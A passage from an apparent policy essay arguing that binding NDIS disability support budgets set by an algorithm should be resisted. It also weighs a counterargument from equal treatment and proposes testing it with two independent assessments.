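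Courts may not fill the gap. In November 2026 the Federal Court refused to restore one person's disability support funding (Australasian Lawyer, *Federal Court dismisses application to restore disability support funding*, 2026). It found no arguable basis for restoring the funding, even though it recognised a risk that the family's informal care would break down. The decision is evidence that judicial help is limited, but it isn't evidence about the algorithm.

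Critics argue that removing people from the process will damage lives. *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (Weisenberger, 2026) draws on interviews with plan managers, who help participants handle their funding. These managers know the participants well, but they also have something to lose. In July the minister for the scheme, Jenny McAllister, accused some of them of poor service and conflicts of interest, and announced that the government intended to move to a selected panel. Their warnings should be considered, but a trial would provide better evidence.

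A budget that nobody can change would do badly on nearly every question. The government has not shown a gain, because forecast savings do not measure whether people get the support they need. Losing care can injure someone within days, while the agency may take months to respond. Some of those affected would struggle to dispute a budget even with good reasons in front of them. Parliament has approved the reform in general, which does not mean it debated what the formula counts. Once experienced planners have left, the system may be as hard to replace as Idaho's.

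Resistance is therefore the better answer to binding budgets set by an algorithm. The agency could still use the software to suggest a figure that planners are free to change. It would not reduce anyone's budget until any review was over, and a tribunal could set the budget itself. This would take more staff time and probably save less money.

A reasonable person could defend a stricter system, because planners may give very different budgets to people with similar needs, and larger ones to those with confident relatives. These inequalities could return if staff can change every figure. Someone who values equal treatment most might accept a formula whose budgets planners cannot change, as long as a tribunal can. The agency could test this view by having two assessors examine the same people independently. If the formula gave each person nearly the same budget after both assessments, planners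 did not, and later checks found that the formula's budgets met people's needs, the case for letting planners override it would be much weaker.
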